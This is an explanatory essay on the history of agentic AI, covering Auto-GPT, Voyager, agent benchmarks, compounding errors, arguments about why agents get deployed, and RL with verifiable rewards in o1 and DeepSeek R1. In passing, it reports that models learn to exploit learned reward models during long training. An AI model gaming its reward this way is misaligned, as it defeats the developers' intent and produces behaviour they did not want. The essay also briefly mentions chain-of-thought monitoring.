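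Every step also cost money. Xiao (2023), in *Auto-GPT Unmasked*, estimated the price of a step that filled GPT-4's context window of about 8,000 tokens. At 3 cents per thousand input tokens and 6 cents per thousand output tokens, a step with 6,400 input tokens and 1,600 output tokens cost 28.8 cents. Fifty such steps would cost $14.40, whether or not the task succeeded. Xiao also pointed out that Auto-GPT couldn't turn a solved problem into a reusable procedure, so the user had to pay for the same reasoning each time.

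### Voyager's library of skills

In May 2023, Wang and colleagues introduced *Voyager*, a system that used GPT-4 to play Minecraft. Voyager wrote each skill as a short program and saved the ones that worked in a library. For each new task, it searched the library for relevant skills, which its new programs could then call. A program for mining iron, for example, could use a single line to call the saved program for making a wooden pickaxe.

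GPT-4 also proposed the next task, based on what the player was carrying and had already achieved. After each attempt, Voyager returned any error messages and game feedback to the model, and another copy of GPT-4 judged whether the attempt had succeeded. If the task still failed after four rounds, Voyager moved on to another, so it could escape the kind of loops that trapped Auto-GPT.

Voyager collected 3.3 times as many different items as the best of the earlier prompting methods it was compared with, including ReAct and Auto-GPT. Without its check on whether tasks had succeeded, it collected 73% fewer items. GPT-4's weights never changed, so all the improvement came from the library and the feedback.

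But the system's task was much easier than VPT's. It received a written description of the game instead of the screen, and its programs used ready-made commands for actions such as walking to a location or mining a block. It still made a diamond tool in only one of three runs.

### Measuring the gap

Three benchmarks from 2023 tested more practical tasks. WebArena, by Zhou and colleagues, contains 812 tasks on working copies of websites, including a shop, a forum and a site for managing code. A program checks either the answer or the final state of the site. GPT-4 completed 14.4% of the tasks, compared with 78.2% for people. When told to stop if a task was impossible, GPT-4 also stopped on more than half of the possible tasks.

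GAIA, by Mialon and colleagues, has 466 questions that have short, definite answers and may require web searches, files or images. People answered 92% correctly. GPT-4 answered 15% correctly, even with a person choosing suitable plugins for each question. Auto-GPT, which ran GPT-4 in a loop, answered 14.4% of the easiest questions, 0.4% of the medium ones, which took five to ten steps, and none of the hardest. GPT-4 without any tools answered 2.6% of the medium questions, so the loop made it worse at them.

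SWE-bench, by Jimenez and colleagues, contains 2,294 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. A system receives a project's code and a description of a problem, and must write a change that passes the project's tests. Claude 2, from the AI company Anthropic, scored highest, solving 1.96% of the problems. There was no human score, but the projects' developers had already fixed every problem.

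The SWE-bench result partly reflected how the test worked. A search program picked some files, and the model had to write its change in a single attempt, without running any code. In 2024, SWE-agent gave GPT-4 Turbo commands for searching, editing and testing code, and the model solved 12.5% of the tasks. Both the model and the scaffold had changed, so the difference can't be attributed to either alone.

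| Benchmark | Best score in the original paper | People | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 14.4% | 78.2% | 58.1%, OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent (January 2025) |
| GAIA | 15% | 92% | 67%, OpenAI's deep research (February 2025) |
| SWE-bench | 1.96% | Not measured | 80.9% on the Verified subset, Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) |

The later WebArena and GAIA scores probably understate what systems can do in late 2026, given how much models have improved since early 2025. The SWE-bench scores aren't directly comparable. In August 2024, OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, which contains 500 problems that passed a review by developers. The developers had found that many of the original problems had vague descriptions or unfair tests.

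In February 2026, OpenAI abandoned that version too, saying it no longer usefully measured coding ability. Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions, for example by requiring a function name that the description never mentioned. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. Because bad tests lower scores and familiar problems raise them, a difference of a few points between two strong models is weak evidence of which one is better at programming.

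### How errors add up

Models that gave good answers in 2023 were still poor at long tasks, partly because each added step was another chance to fail. If each step has probability p of being right and a single error ruins the task, a task of n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ.

| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | Almost 0% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
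| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

Raising a system's accuracy on each step from 99% to 99.9% cuts its error rate to a tenth and lets it complete tasks about ten times as long at the same success rate. This is one reason progress on long tasks can look sudden even when the gain in accuracy is small.

The formula assumes that errors are independent, meaning that success at one step doesn't change the chance of success at the next, but real errors tend to cluster. Suppose a system never makes a mistake on half of its tasks and is 98% reliable per step on the others. Its average reliability per step is still 99%, but it completes 57% of tasks with 100 steps instead of 37%. Errors can also make further errors more likely, as in Ross's kart-racing experiment.

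The assumption that every error is fatal matters even more. If a system notices and repairs 90% of its mistakes, an error rate of 1% per step becomes an effective rate of 0.1%, and its success rate over 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. If it repairs only half of its mistakes, the success rate rises to 61%. To repair a mistake, the system needs some sign that it has made one, such as a failed test. The mistake also has to be reversible, like a faulty function that can be rewritten, rather than an email that has already been sent.

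The models of 2023 had little training in recovering from mistakes. Text on the internet often contains a question and its answer but, as Sang and colleagues point out, rarely all the steps between them. RLHF didn't fill this gap in InstructGPT, because it rewarded single responses. A scaffold could show a model that its last action had failed, but the model often repeated it.

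## 2023: the claim that practical skill drives deployment

Language models of 2023 rarely finished long tasks, but companies and hobbyists were already building agentic systems on top of them. That June, Chan and colleagues proposed that people deploy more agentic systems because the systems have gained practical skills. They were writing to persuade researchers who study the harms of algorithms to prepare before such systems became common, so their explanation of past deployment also had to support a forecast.

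### The argument and its premises

Chan and colleagues don't set out their argument formally, but it comes to roughly this:

1. Researchers have repeatedly overcome the technical obstacles to more agentic systems.
2. As systems have become more agentic, they have also become more useful for practical work.
3. Organizations deploy systems that are useful to them.
4. Deployment of agentic systems has therefore grown because of their skills.
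5. The incentives remain strong and few rules stand in the way, so the trend will probably continue.

The history from DQN to DreamerV3 supports the first premise well, although a list of successes leaves out the projects that failed.

The second premise is weaker. AlphaZero planned much further ahead than ChatGPT did in 2023, but ChatGPT was useful to far more people. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that a system that handles many kinds of tasks is plausibly more useful than a narrow one, however agentic it is. Much of the growth in usefulness may therefore have come from systems handling more kinds of tasks, in which case agency and usefulness could have risen together without one causing the other.

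For the forecast, they list several further factors:

- Agentic systems could save money because they need fewer people to make decisions or write out procedures. They may also find solutions that people would miss, as AlphaGo did with a move against Lee Sedol that looked like a mistake.
- Armed forces may fear that waiting for human decisions will leave them slower than their rivals, so one country's deployment could push others to follow.
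- Building such systems satisfies scientific curiosity and brings prestige, which helps researchers' careers, companies' recruitment and countries' reputations.
- Regulation was weak. The draft EU AI Act and British proposals dealt with particular uses of AI and did not cover the development of agentic systems as such.
- Agency may emerge without anyone designing it. Larger language models had turned out to be able to reason in steps, for example, which helps with long tasks.

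Military rivalry, prestige and weak regulation could all increase deployment even if the systems stopped improving. Practical skill therefore matters much less in forecasting deployment than in explaining past deployment.

### Reinforcement learning in business

Chan and colleagues cite several examples of past deployment: reinforcement learning in cooling systems, Amazon's supply chain, and recommendations at YouTube, Meta and Spotify. They don't report how much any of these systems improved results. They also say there had not yet been widespread public deployment of systems that can make decisions in open-ended environments over long periods, so their examples are much narrower systems.

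Cooling has the best public documentation:

| Where | What the system did | What people or older controls did | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google data centres, 2016 | Recommended settings | Operators reviewed the recommendations and made the changes | 40% less energy for cooling |
| Google data centres, 2018 | Changed the settings itself | Operators set limits and could take over at any time | About 30% less energy per unit of cooling |
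| Two commercial sites, 2022 | Chose targets for the existing controllers | The existing controls took over if no action was safe | 9% and 13% less energy |

The developers reported these gains themselves. In 2016, DeepMind described neural networks trained on past sensor readings to predict a data centre's energy efficiency, and its temperature and pressure over the next hour. The 40% saving applied only to cooling, and it reduced the centre's energy use for everything besides computing by 15%. If a centre used 12 units of energy on these overheads for every 100 units used by its computers, it would save 1.8 units, or 1.6% of its total consumption.

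Google moved to direct control partly because its operators found the recommendations took too much effort to carry out, as Gamble and Gao (2018) explain in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*. Every five minutes, the new system read thousands of sensors and predicted how possible actions would affect energy use. It discarded actions that it was unsure about or that broke safety rules, then sent the best remaining ones to the data centre, where local controls checked them again before carrying them out.

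According to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018), this was the first time Google had trusted a self-taught algorithm to manage part of its infrastructure. Google switched from recommendations to direct control to save its operators work. But it limited the system to a narrower range of settings than it could have used, accepting smaller savings in return for safety. The 2016 and 2018 figures use different measures, so they don't show whether direct control saved more or less energy than the recommendations had.

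The system also kept improving after Google deployed it. Over nine months, its efficiency gain rose from 12% to about 30%, while its training data grew from roughly 12 million examples to more than 80 million. Gamble and Gao attribute the improvement to the extra data. If they are right, some of the system's skill resulted from its deployment, whereas Chan and colleagues argue that skill drives deployment.

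It is unclear whether Google's cooling system used reinforcement learning (RL), which DeepMind's 2016 description doesn't mention. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count the system as RL without a public primary source showing that it did more than predict outcomes and choose the best one. *Data Center Cooling using Model-predictive Control* (2018), by Lu, Ryu and colleagues on a different Google team, describes an RL system that learned to regulate temperature and airflow on a server floor within a few hours. Chan and colleagues' claim depends less on the training method than on what the system did, and the 2018 system chose actions and carried them out.

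The commercial sites provide clearer evidence about reinforcement learning. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo et al., 2022) describes live experiments by DeepMind, Google and Trane, a maker of building-management systems. Commercial buildings are harder to cool efficiently than data centres because demand changes as people come and go. But as the survey notes, these were two experiments, not a lasting rollout.

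The evidence on Amazon reveals little about practical benefits. In their slides *Reinforcement Learning for Supply Chains*, Madeka, Foster and Kakade describe the company's core problems as sequences of decisions, the kind of problem RL is meant for. They also warn that "Real-world RL is hard", citing difficulties including exploration and credit assignment.

Recommender systems, which don't need an employee to approve each choice, show why a company might want a longer horizon. Suppose viewers click on video A 30% of the time and watch for five minutes, while they click on video B 20% of the time and watch a series of videos for 20 minutes. A system that predicts clicks would show A. A system that learns from total viewing time would show B, because B leads to an average of four minutes of viewing each time it is shown, compared with one and a half for A.

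This skill is practical for the company, but it may not benefit the viewer. Chan and colleagues warn that a recommender with a long horizon has an incentive to change what its users want if that keeps them watching. "Useful" in the third premise must therefore mean useful to whoever deploys the system.

### Tools and agents

Google's move from recommendations to direct control closely matches Holden Karnofsky's 2012 distinction between tools and agents. Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, drew it while criticizing the Singularity Institute, an organization concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. The forum post *Tools versus agents* quotes his definitions. A tool and an agent both calculate which action would best achieve some objective. The tool then explains the result to a person, while the agent carries out the action.

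*Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reposts Karnofsky's argument, which uses Google Maps as an example of a tool. Google Maps compares routes and displays the best one, which the driver can reject. Karnofsky thought programmers could separate calculating from acting in almost all existing software. He expected that even a very advanced AI could work as a tool, which would make it extremely useful and much safer than an agent.

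Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, replied in 2016 with *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. He argued that agents would outcompete tools for two main reasons.

The first is economic. When one step of a process gets faster, the slower steps increasingly limit the whole. If a program takes a minute to choose an action and a person takes another minute to approve it, making the program 60 times as fast reduces the total from 120 seconds to 61. Speeding up the program further can save at most one more second, whereas removing the person would save 60. As the program gets faster, removing human approval therefore saves a larger share of the total time.

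People can also stop adding anything useful. Players in "advanced chess" competitions at first used programs to check their own moves, and later chose among moves the programs suggested. By about 2007, according to Branwen, players were increasingly losing because of human mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square.

Branwen's second reason is that the ability to act makes a system more intelligent. An agent can choose which data to collect, how long to think about a problem and when to consult an outside source. It can also choose to only give advice, so in principle it should never do worse than a tool. ReAct's results partly support him, since the model invented fewer facts when it could look things up.

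This second argument holds only once the agent has learned when not to act. Until then, its mistakes take effect immediately, while a person can ignore a tool's bad advice. Google's narrower limits in 2018 were a sensible response to that problem, but they also prevented its agent from taking some actions that an unrestricted tool could recommend.

Branwen accepts that laws, unusual circumstances and fear of rare disasters may slow or stop adoption. He still expects people to prefer agents "unless they're considerably worse", because speed or low cost can make up for some loss of quality. On this view, organizations might deploy an agent less skilled than the person it replaces.

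Eric Drexler, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, disagreed that advanced AI would have to be a general agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he proposed that developers could provide almost any useful ability through a collection of services, each with a bounded task. A translation service, for instance, could have broad knowledge of the world without pursuing any goal beyond the translation. Developers could combine such services for larger projects, as a self-driving car with a voice interface combines vision, planning and speech recognition.

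Drexler agreed that competition might require faster responses than people can manage in some situations. But he thought people could make strategic decisions at their own pace, with AI systems offering them excellent options. He called the arguments for handing over strategic control "surprisingly weak".

Drexler and Branwen disagree less than they seem to. Drexler's services include agents with stable, bounded tasks, so Google's cooling controller fits both views. It acts without human approval, but only to save energy within limits that people set. Branwen's economic argument explains well why a company would remove human approval from thousands of routine decisions, but it is much less convincing for a decision that the company makes once a year and can easily spend a few days considering.

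Drexler saw few advantages in building a single agent with broad goals, though he admitted that people might build one anyway, for example to make as much money as possible. Chan and colleagues' business examples all involve bounded tasks, so they don't settle whether he was right. Auto-GPT accepted almost any goal but was too unreliable to show that such agents were worth deploying.

### Deploying systems that don't work

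Organizations also deploy automated systems that lack the skills they are supposed to have. For *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022), Raji, Kumar and colleagues took a public database of over 800 incidents and controversies and selected 283 from 2012 to 2021. In each, the technology had supposedly used AI, machine learning or data, and its failure had reportedly caused harm. They found several kinds of failure:

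- Some tasks were impossible, such as judging from a person's face whether they were a criminal.
- Developers made poor designs, used bad data or left out safety features. Idaho's formula for setting disability assistance relied on records so faulty that its developers had to discard two-thirds of them.
- Some systems failed when conditions changed or people used them in unexpected ways. Las Vegas police used unsuitable photos in almost half of their face-recognition searches in one year.
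- Sellers exaggerated. ScaleFactor said its AI could replace accountants for small businesses, but former employees reported that human accountants did most of the work.

Because Raji and colleagues looked only for failures, their study can't show how common they are. Most of the systems they studied classified people or made predictions, and were not very agentic. But the study does show that an organization may deploy a system without good evidence that it works.

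Many of these cases still fit a weaker version of Chan and colleagues' explanation, in which people deploy systems they believe are skilled. Hundreds of hospitals used a model from the software company Epic to predict sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. They may well have expected it to work, but outside researchers later found that it adapted poorly to other hospitals. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) describes a similar risk with general-purpose AI, because even an informative evaluation may not reveal how a system will behave in practice.

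Other cases are harder to explain as honest mistakes. New York's transit authority went ahead with a face-recognition program after a pilot with a reported error rate of 100%. In Indiana, which had signed a $1.4 billion contract for a system to automate welfare decisions, the governor persisted with the system although denials of applications had risen by 54%. Raji and colleagues suggest that public agencies may adopt AI as a symbol of progress or to disguise unpopular policies.

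Failure sometimes ends a deployment. MD Anderson, a cancer centre in Texas, cancelled its work with IBM's Watson after spending $62 million without results. Skill may therefore affect whether an organization keeps a system more than whether it buys one.

Chan and colleagues consider this objection. They agree that failures could discourage organizations from adopting more agentic systems, but think hype and large investments are stronger forces. They expect developers' current difficulties to be "surpassed or ignored in the pressure to deploy".

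"Surpass" and "ignore" imply different causes of deployment. If developers surpass a limitation, the system becomes more skilled, which may explain why people deploy it. If they ignore the limitation, something else has to explain the deployment, such as competition or investors' expectations. The distinction hardly affects the forecast, because deployment increases either way, but it weakens the claim that skill was the cause. Regulators would get useful warning from tests of ability if developers surpass limitations, but might learn more from contracts and investment if developers ignore them.

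### Three readings of the claim

Chan and colleagues don't say whether "deployment happens because of skill" means that skill is necessary for deployment, that it is sufficient, or that it determines how fast deployment grows. Each claim would require different evidence.

If skill is necessary, organizations won't deploy an agentic system that can't do its job. Long use of a system that its owners know is failing would refute this, but a short trial would not, since people often have to try a system to find out whether it works. The New York and Indiana cases are close to that kind of long use, though neither system was very agentic. Auto-GPT's GitHub stars are weaker evidence, since they don't show long use.

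To test this reading, researchers also have to define the system's job in advance. Almost any deployment serves somebody's purpose, so if every purpose counts, no evidence could show that an organization had deployed an unskilled system. Someone could argue, for example, that Indiana's system was skilled at reducing the number of people who received welfare.

The claim that skill is sufficient is much stronger, because it implies that organizations will deploy any agentic system that can do useful work. Good evidence against it would be a system that performed well under real conditions and cost less than the alternatives, but that nobody used because of legal liability or the risk of a rare disaster. Such cases are hard to find because companies have little reason to publicize systems they chose not to use. High scores in games or on benchmarks are not enough to show that a system can do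 useful work, since they may not carry over to real conditions. Lu and colleagues note that unexpected events and expensive failures often complicate the use of reinforcement learning in physical systems.

The claim most plausibly means that the skill of systems determines how quickly organizations deploy them. If so, deployment should speed up after systems improve, and the tasks they do best should be among the first that organizations hand over. The claim would be weaker if deployment jumped after a price cut or a surge in investment while skill stayed the same, or if systems improved greatly but organizations took many years to use them.

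Testing this claim requires dated measurements of both skill and deployment, compared across tasks or industries where skill improved at different times. Showing that both rose would not be enough, because investment was rising too. Researchers would also need to account for systems like Google's, which improve because they are in use. Chan and colleagues offer no such comparison. Their examples include only systems that companies had deployed, and no equally capable ones that companies had rejected.

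### Is deployment inevitable?

Another objection is that the argument is technologically deterministic, meaning that it treats technical progress as inevitable and as the force that shapes society. Chan and colleagues warn that if progress is seen as inevitable, nobody seems responsible for it and there seems to be little point in regulating it. They add that this view neglects the social conditions that help determine who is harmed.

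They accept that these dangers are real but deny that their work depends on determinism. A person can campaign to ban some agentic systems while also studying how to reduce the harm if the campaign fails. They recognize that this research may make deployment look inevitable, and recommend that researchers present it carefully. Elsewhere in the paper, they say that giving up control to such systems would result from collective human decisions.

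This is a good answer to the charge that they encourage fatalism, but a weaker defense of their explanation of past deployment. That explanation covers what systems can do in detail and includes little about who decided to use them. The incentives and regulatory gaps they list later provide some of what is missing.

Their policy proposals also leave room for human choice. One would set a level of agency above which governments could forbid systems in sectors such as energy, finance and health care. The ban would apply no matter how well a system worked, so the proposal makes sense only if skill is not sufficient for deployment.

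## 2024 and 2025: reinforcement learning on answers that can be checked

RL can give language models the practice in recovering from mistakes that they lacked in 2023. But a model can learn to exploit the reward model used in RLHF, especially during long training. In 2024 and 2025, developers made rapid progress by training models on problems whose answers a program can check.

### From preferences to automatic checks

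In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program computes the reward by checking the model's answer. For a maths problem, it compares the final answer with the known one. For a programming problem, it runs the model's code on a set of tests. The model usually gets 1 for passing and 0 for failing. Preferences, by contrast, are an imperfect target for RL because they are subjective, as Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* explains.

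The check needs no human raters, so developers can run it on millions of attempts. It covers only the result, as in Go, so the model can reach the answer in any way that works.

### OpenAI's o1

OpenAI released an early version of o1, a model that writes a long chain of thought before it answers, on 12 September 2024. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), reinforcement learning taught the model to correct its mistakes, break difficult steps into simpler ones and try another approach when the current one fails.

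OpenAI reported that o1's accuracy on the AIME, a maths exam for strong American high-school students, rose steadily with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent reasoning about each problem. Its charts of both trends plot computation on a logarithmic scale, so each further gain of the same size required multiplying the computation instead of adding a fixed amount.

| Model and method | AIME 2024 score |
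|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12% |
| o1, one attempt | 74% |
| o1, most common answer among 64 attempts | 83% |
| o1, best of 1,000 attempts as ranked by a learned scoring function | 93% |

OpenAI's appendix lists GPT-4o's score on a single attempt as 9%, which makes the gap slightly larger. In programming contests, o1 reached the 89th percentile of human competitors, while GPT-4o reached the 11th.

The gains were uneven. People preferred o1-preview, the early version of o1, to GPT-4o for maths, code and data analysis, but not for some writing tasks. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 results* reports modest scores on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which a system infers a visual rule from a few examples. Later reasoning models scored far higher on the first version of the test.

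OpenAI's announcement of o1 doesn't describe the algorithm, the training problems or the rewards. The company also hid the raw chain of thought from users and showed them a summary, partly for competitive reasons and partly so that it could monitor the model's unedited reasoning. Outsiders therefore had to guess how o1 worked. *o1 a technical primer* infers that o1 learned to search within its own chain of thought, without a separate search program like AlphaGo's.

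### R1-Zero: reasoning without worked examples

The Chinese company DeepSeek published much more about its own reasoning model, R1, which it released in January 2025. The team's study, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), appeared in *Nature* that September. It describes R1-Zero, an experimental model the team trained before R1 to test whether RL could produce good reasoning without worked examples.

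DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from DeepSeek-V3 Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion weights. Developers usually train such a model to imitate good solutions before they apply RL. The team skipped this stage because they suspected that human examples would limit what the model explored. In the prompt, they asked only that R1-Zero write its reasoning in one marked section and its answer in another.

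The reward had two equally weighted parts. The accuracy reward depended on whether the final answer matched the known one or the code passed its tests, and the format reward on whether the model had used the marked sections. Neither part depended on the quality of the reasoning. The team had considered using neural networks to score the reasoning but found that models learned to exploit such networks during long training.

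*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the longer technical report, describes the team's collection of reasoning problems:

- 26,000 maths problems, from regional contests to international olympiads
- 17,000 programming contest problems, plus 8,000 bugs from real software projects
- 22,000 multiple-choice science questions
- 15,000 logic problems

The team left out mathematical proofs because it is hard to check automatically whether a proof is correct.

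R1-Zero made 16 attempts at each of 32 problems in every training step, or about 5.3 million attempts over 10,400 steps. Its average score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or 86.7% when the team took the most common of several answers to each problem. Both final scores were well above the average human competitor's.

R1-Zero's responses also grew much longer during training. It began to check its work, reconsider earlier steps and try alternative solutions, although it was given no demonstrations of this during RL. At one point, it suddenly started using "wait" much more often when it reconsidered a step. Guo and colleagues call this an "aha moment" and attribute the growth in thinking time solely to the model's own adaptation.

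Two details in their own account weaken that claim. First, at step 8,200, the team doubled the maximum length of a response from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and length jumped. A higher limit allows long attempts to reach an answer and earn a reward, though it doesn't force a model to write more. Second, although the RL stage used no examples of reasoning, R1-Zero had already seen many in pretraining. Its pretraining data contained many maths and programming texts, including web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models.

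### How GRPO compares attempts

PPO calculates advantages by comparing the reward with a second network's forecast of it. The reward is hard to forecast during long reasoning, because the model may later reject what it has written so far. The second network is also usually about as large as the model, so training takes a lot more memory and computation.

DeepSeek instead used group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The model makes several attempts at the same problem, and the group's average reward replaces the forecast:

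advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose 2 of 8 attempts are right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. A right answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and a wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. Training then makes the right attempts more probable and the wrong ones less probable.

| Right answers out of 8 | Advantage of a right answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
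|---|---|---|
| 0 | None to reward | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | None to penalize |

A rare success gets a large advantage, so the model learns a lot from it. If the attempts at a problem all fail or all succeed, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing. *Scaling Up RL* (NVIDIA, 2025) describes removing such problems during training for this reason.

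GRPO keeps PPO's clipping and also penalizes the model for moving away from a reference model. DeepSeek replaced the reference with the latest version of the model every 400 steps, so the penalty slowed the model's changes but did not keep it close to its starting point.

GRPO assigns credit coarsely, giving every token in a response the same advantage, so it needs many attempts to separate useful steps from useless ones.

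The choice of algorithm probably mattered less than the reward. In DeepSeek's comparison on maths problems, PPO with its usual settings did considerably worse than GRPO, but it came close after careful tuning. GRPO's main advantage was needing less tuning and computation.

### Why pretraining made exploration easier

When every attempt in a group fails, the difficulty is the same as in Montezuma's Revenge, where random play almost never reached the key. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the probability of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

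| Success rate per attempt | Chance of a success in 8 attempts | Chance of a success in 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 0.0008% | 0.006% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 6% |
| 1% | 8% | 47% |
| 10% | 57% | 99.9% |

A network with random weights writes random text, so its success rate would be even lower than the one in the first row. Pretraining raises the success rate enough that a practical number of attempts will include some successes. R1-Zero solved 15.6% of AIME problems at the start of reinforcement learning. If it had had that same chance of solving each problem, 16 attempts at a problem would have included a right answer 93% of the time. But success rates differ between problems, so the model could learn from many of them right away but couldn't learn from the hardest ones at all.

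Models can become able to solve the hardest problems later in training. Understanding AI points out that as a model learns to reason for longer, it starts to solve some problems it used to fail, and training can then reinforce these new successes.

*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, cites a proof by Davis and Recht that reinforcement learning of this kind can't make progress if the model never produces a correct answer. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) cites a related result that, in many cases, reinforcement learning succeeds only if the pretrained model already has a reasonable chance of producing good answers.

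### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. The model was also poor at writing and general questions. DeepSeek trained R1 in four further stages:

1. The team collected several thousand correct solutions from R1-Zero. People rewrote some of them in a more conversational style, a language model rewrote the rest, and people checked the results. The base model then learned to imitate them.
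2. It trained with RL on reasoning problems, with an extra reward for the share of words in the right language. This reward slightly reduced accuracy, but the team accepted the loss to make the reasoning readable.
3. The team produced about 600,000 examples of reasoning by generating several responses to each problem and keeping only the correct ones. They added 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing and translation, and trained the model to imitate all of them.
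4. The last stage was RL with both automatic checks and reward models that predicted people's preferences.

| Model | AIME 2024 | Following instructions (IF-Eval) | Preferred responses (AlpacaEval 2.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9% | 46.6% | 24.7% |
| After stage 1 | 59.0% | 71.7% | 50.1% |
| After stage 2 | 74.0% | 72.0% | 55.8% |
| After stage 3 | 78.1% | 78.1% | 62.1% |
| R1, after stage 4 | 79.8% | 83.3% | 87.6% |

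R1 was only slightly better than R1-Zero on the AIME, so the later stages mostly made the model more useful in other ways. They also gave it a habit of reasoning in the first person. The team warns that this style came from their own choices and doesn't show that the model has humanlike intelligence.

Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) quotes a researcher who calls R1 "quite influential". R1 was still far from a capable agentic system. It couldn't use tools such as search engines, and DeepSeek did little RL on software engineering because each attempt took too long to evaluate.

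### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

If RL can only reinforce what a model already does some of the time, it may make the model more reliable without enabling it to solve anything new. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this with pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. Pass@k measures reliability when k is 1, and shows how many problems the model can solve at all when k is in the hundreds.

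The two can move in opposite directions. In this made-up example, RL makes a model much better at problem A but eliminates its rare successes on problem B:

| | Success rate on A | Success rate on B | Average with 1 attempt | Average with 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 10% | 2% | 6% | Almost 100% |
| After RL | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in maths, programming and problems with images. Models trained with RL solved more problems when given few attempts, but their base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. With 128 attempts at Minerva, a maths and science benchmark, a 32-billion-weight base model solved about 9% more of the problems than the version trained with RL. In the team's own training runs, accuracy with one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5% on the training problems, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

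The base models could have guessed some of their right answers. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. To check, the researchers read the reasoning behind right answers to problems that the models rarely solved. In a set of school maths problems, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems, compared with 23 of 25 for the model with RL. On the AIME, the figures were five of six and four of six. These samples are small, but the programming results support the same conclusion, and a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

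The team also compared RL with distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate the reasoning of a stronger one. A model distilled from R1 did better than its base model no matter how many attempts each was allowed. Distillation can therefore add solutions that the small model would not have found by itself.

The study covered open models with up to 32 billion weights. Most of these models had gone through fairly short RL training on problems answered in a single response. Yue and colleagues left open whether much more training could change the result and suggested that better exploration or interaction with an environment might help.

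In *Scaling Up RL*, NVIDIA tested longer training on a model with 1.5 billion weights, using about 16,000 GPU-hours and tasks in maths, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. To prevent entropy collapse, in which a model settles on a narrow range of responses and stops exploring, the team allowed larger increases in the probability of unlikely tokens than PPO normally does. They also periodically reset the reference model so that the penalty for diverging from it wouldn't limit further learning. First-attempt scores rose by 14.7% in maths, 13.9% in coding and 54.8% on logic puzzles.

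These results show that RL can keep improving a model for much longer than many researchers had tried. But Yue and colleagues also expect first-attempt scores to rise, so the results don't refute them. The model also started with an advantage because it was a distilled version of R1.

Work from 2026 is divided:

- *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RL can create new abilities by improving simple skills that the model then combines.
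- *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found 13 patterns of activity inside a model that had no measurable link to reasoning early in RL but did have one by the end. It treats them as evidence that RL built new behaviour, though a pattern too weak to measure may already have been there.
- *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims that RL can take a model beyond its base model if the training problems follow a curriculum.
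- Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, conclude that RL only makes existing ability more reliable. In their experiment, accuracy rose from 58.0% to 61.3% with one attempt and from 94.5% to 96.9% with 256. They also found that the model's internal signals of reasoning errors hardly changed during training.

Bangera and Gupta's numbers only partly support their conclusion. The base model solved 94.5% of the problems within 256 attempts, so it already had most of the ability. But that share rose after RL, while Yue and colleagues found that it fell. The training also improved first-attempt accuracy by only 3.3 points, so the result is weak evidence of what longer or more intensive training can do.

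Part of the disagreement is about what counts as new. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, and a model gets each right 40% of the time. It solves the whole problem about once in 10,000 attempts, and even with 256 attempts it has only a 3% chance of succeeding at least once. If RL on easier problems raises each step to 90%, the model solves the whole problem 35% of the time. RL has only made each existing skill more reliable, but the model can now solve a problem that was practically out of reach.

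The evidence suggests that RL made the models Yue and colleagues tested more reliable rather than giving them new abilities, but it doesn't establish a general limit on RL. The survey on reward modelling similarly concludes that RL mostly improves reliability on problems a model can already solve, but may produce new behaviour on problems at the edge of its ability.

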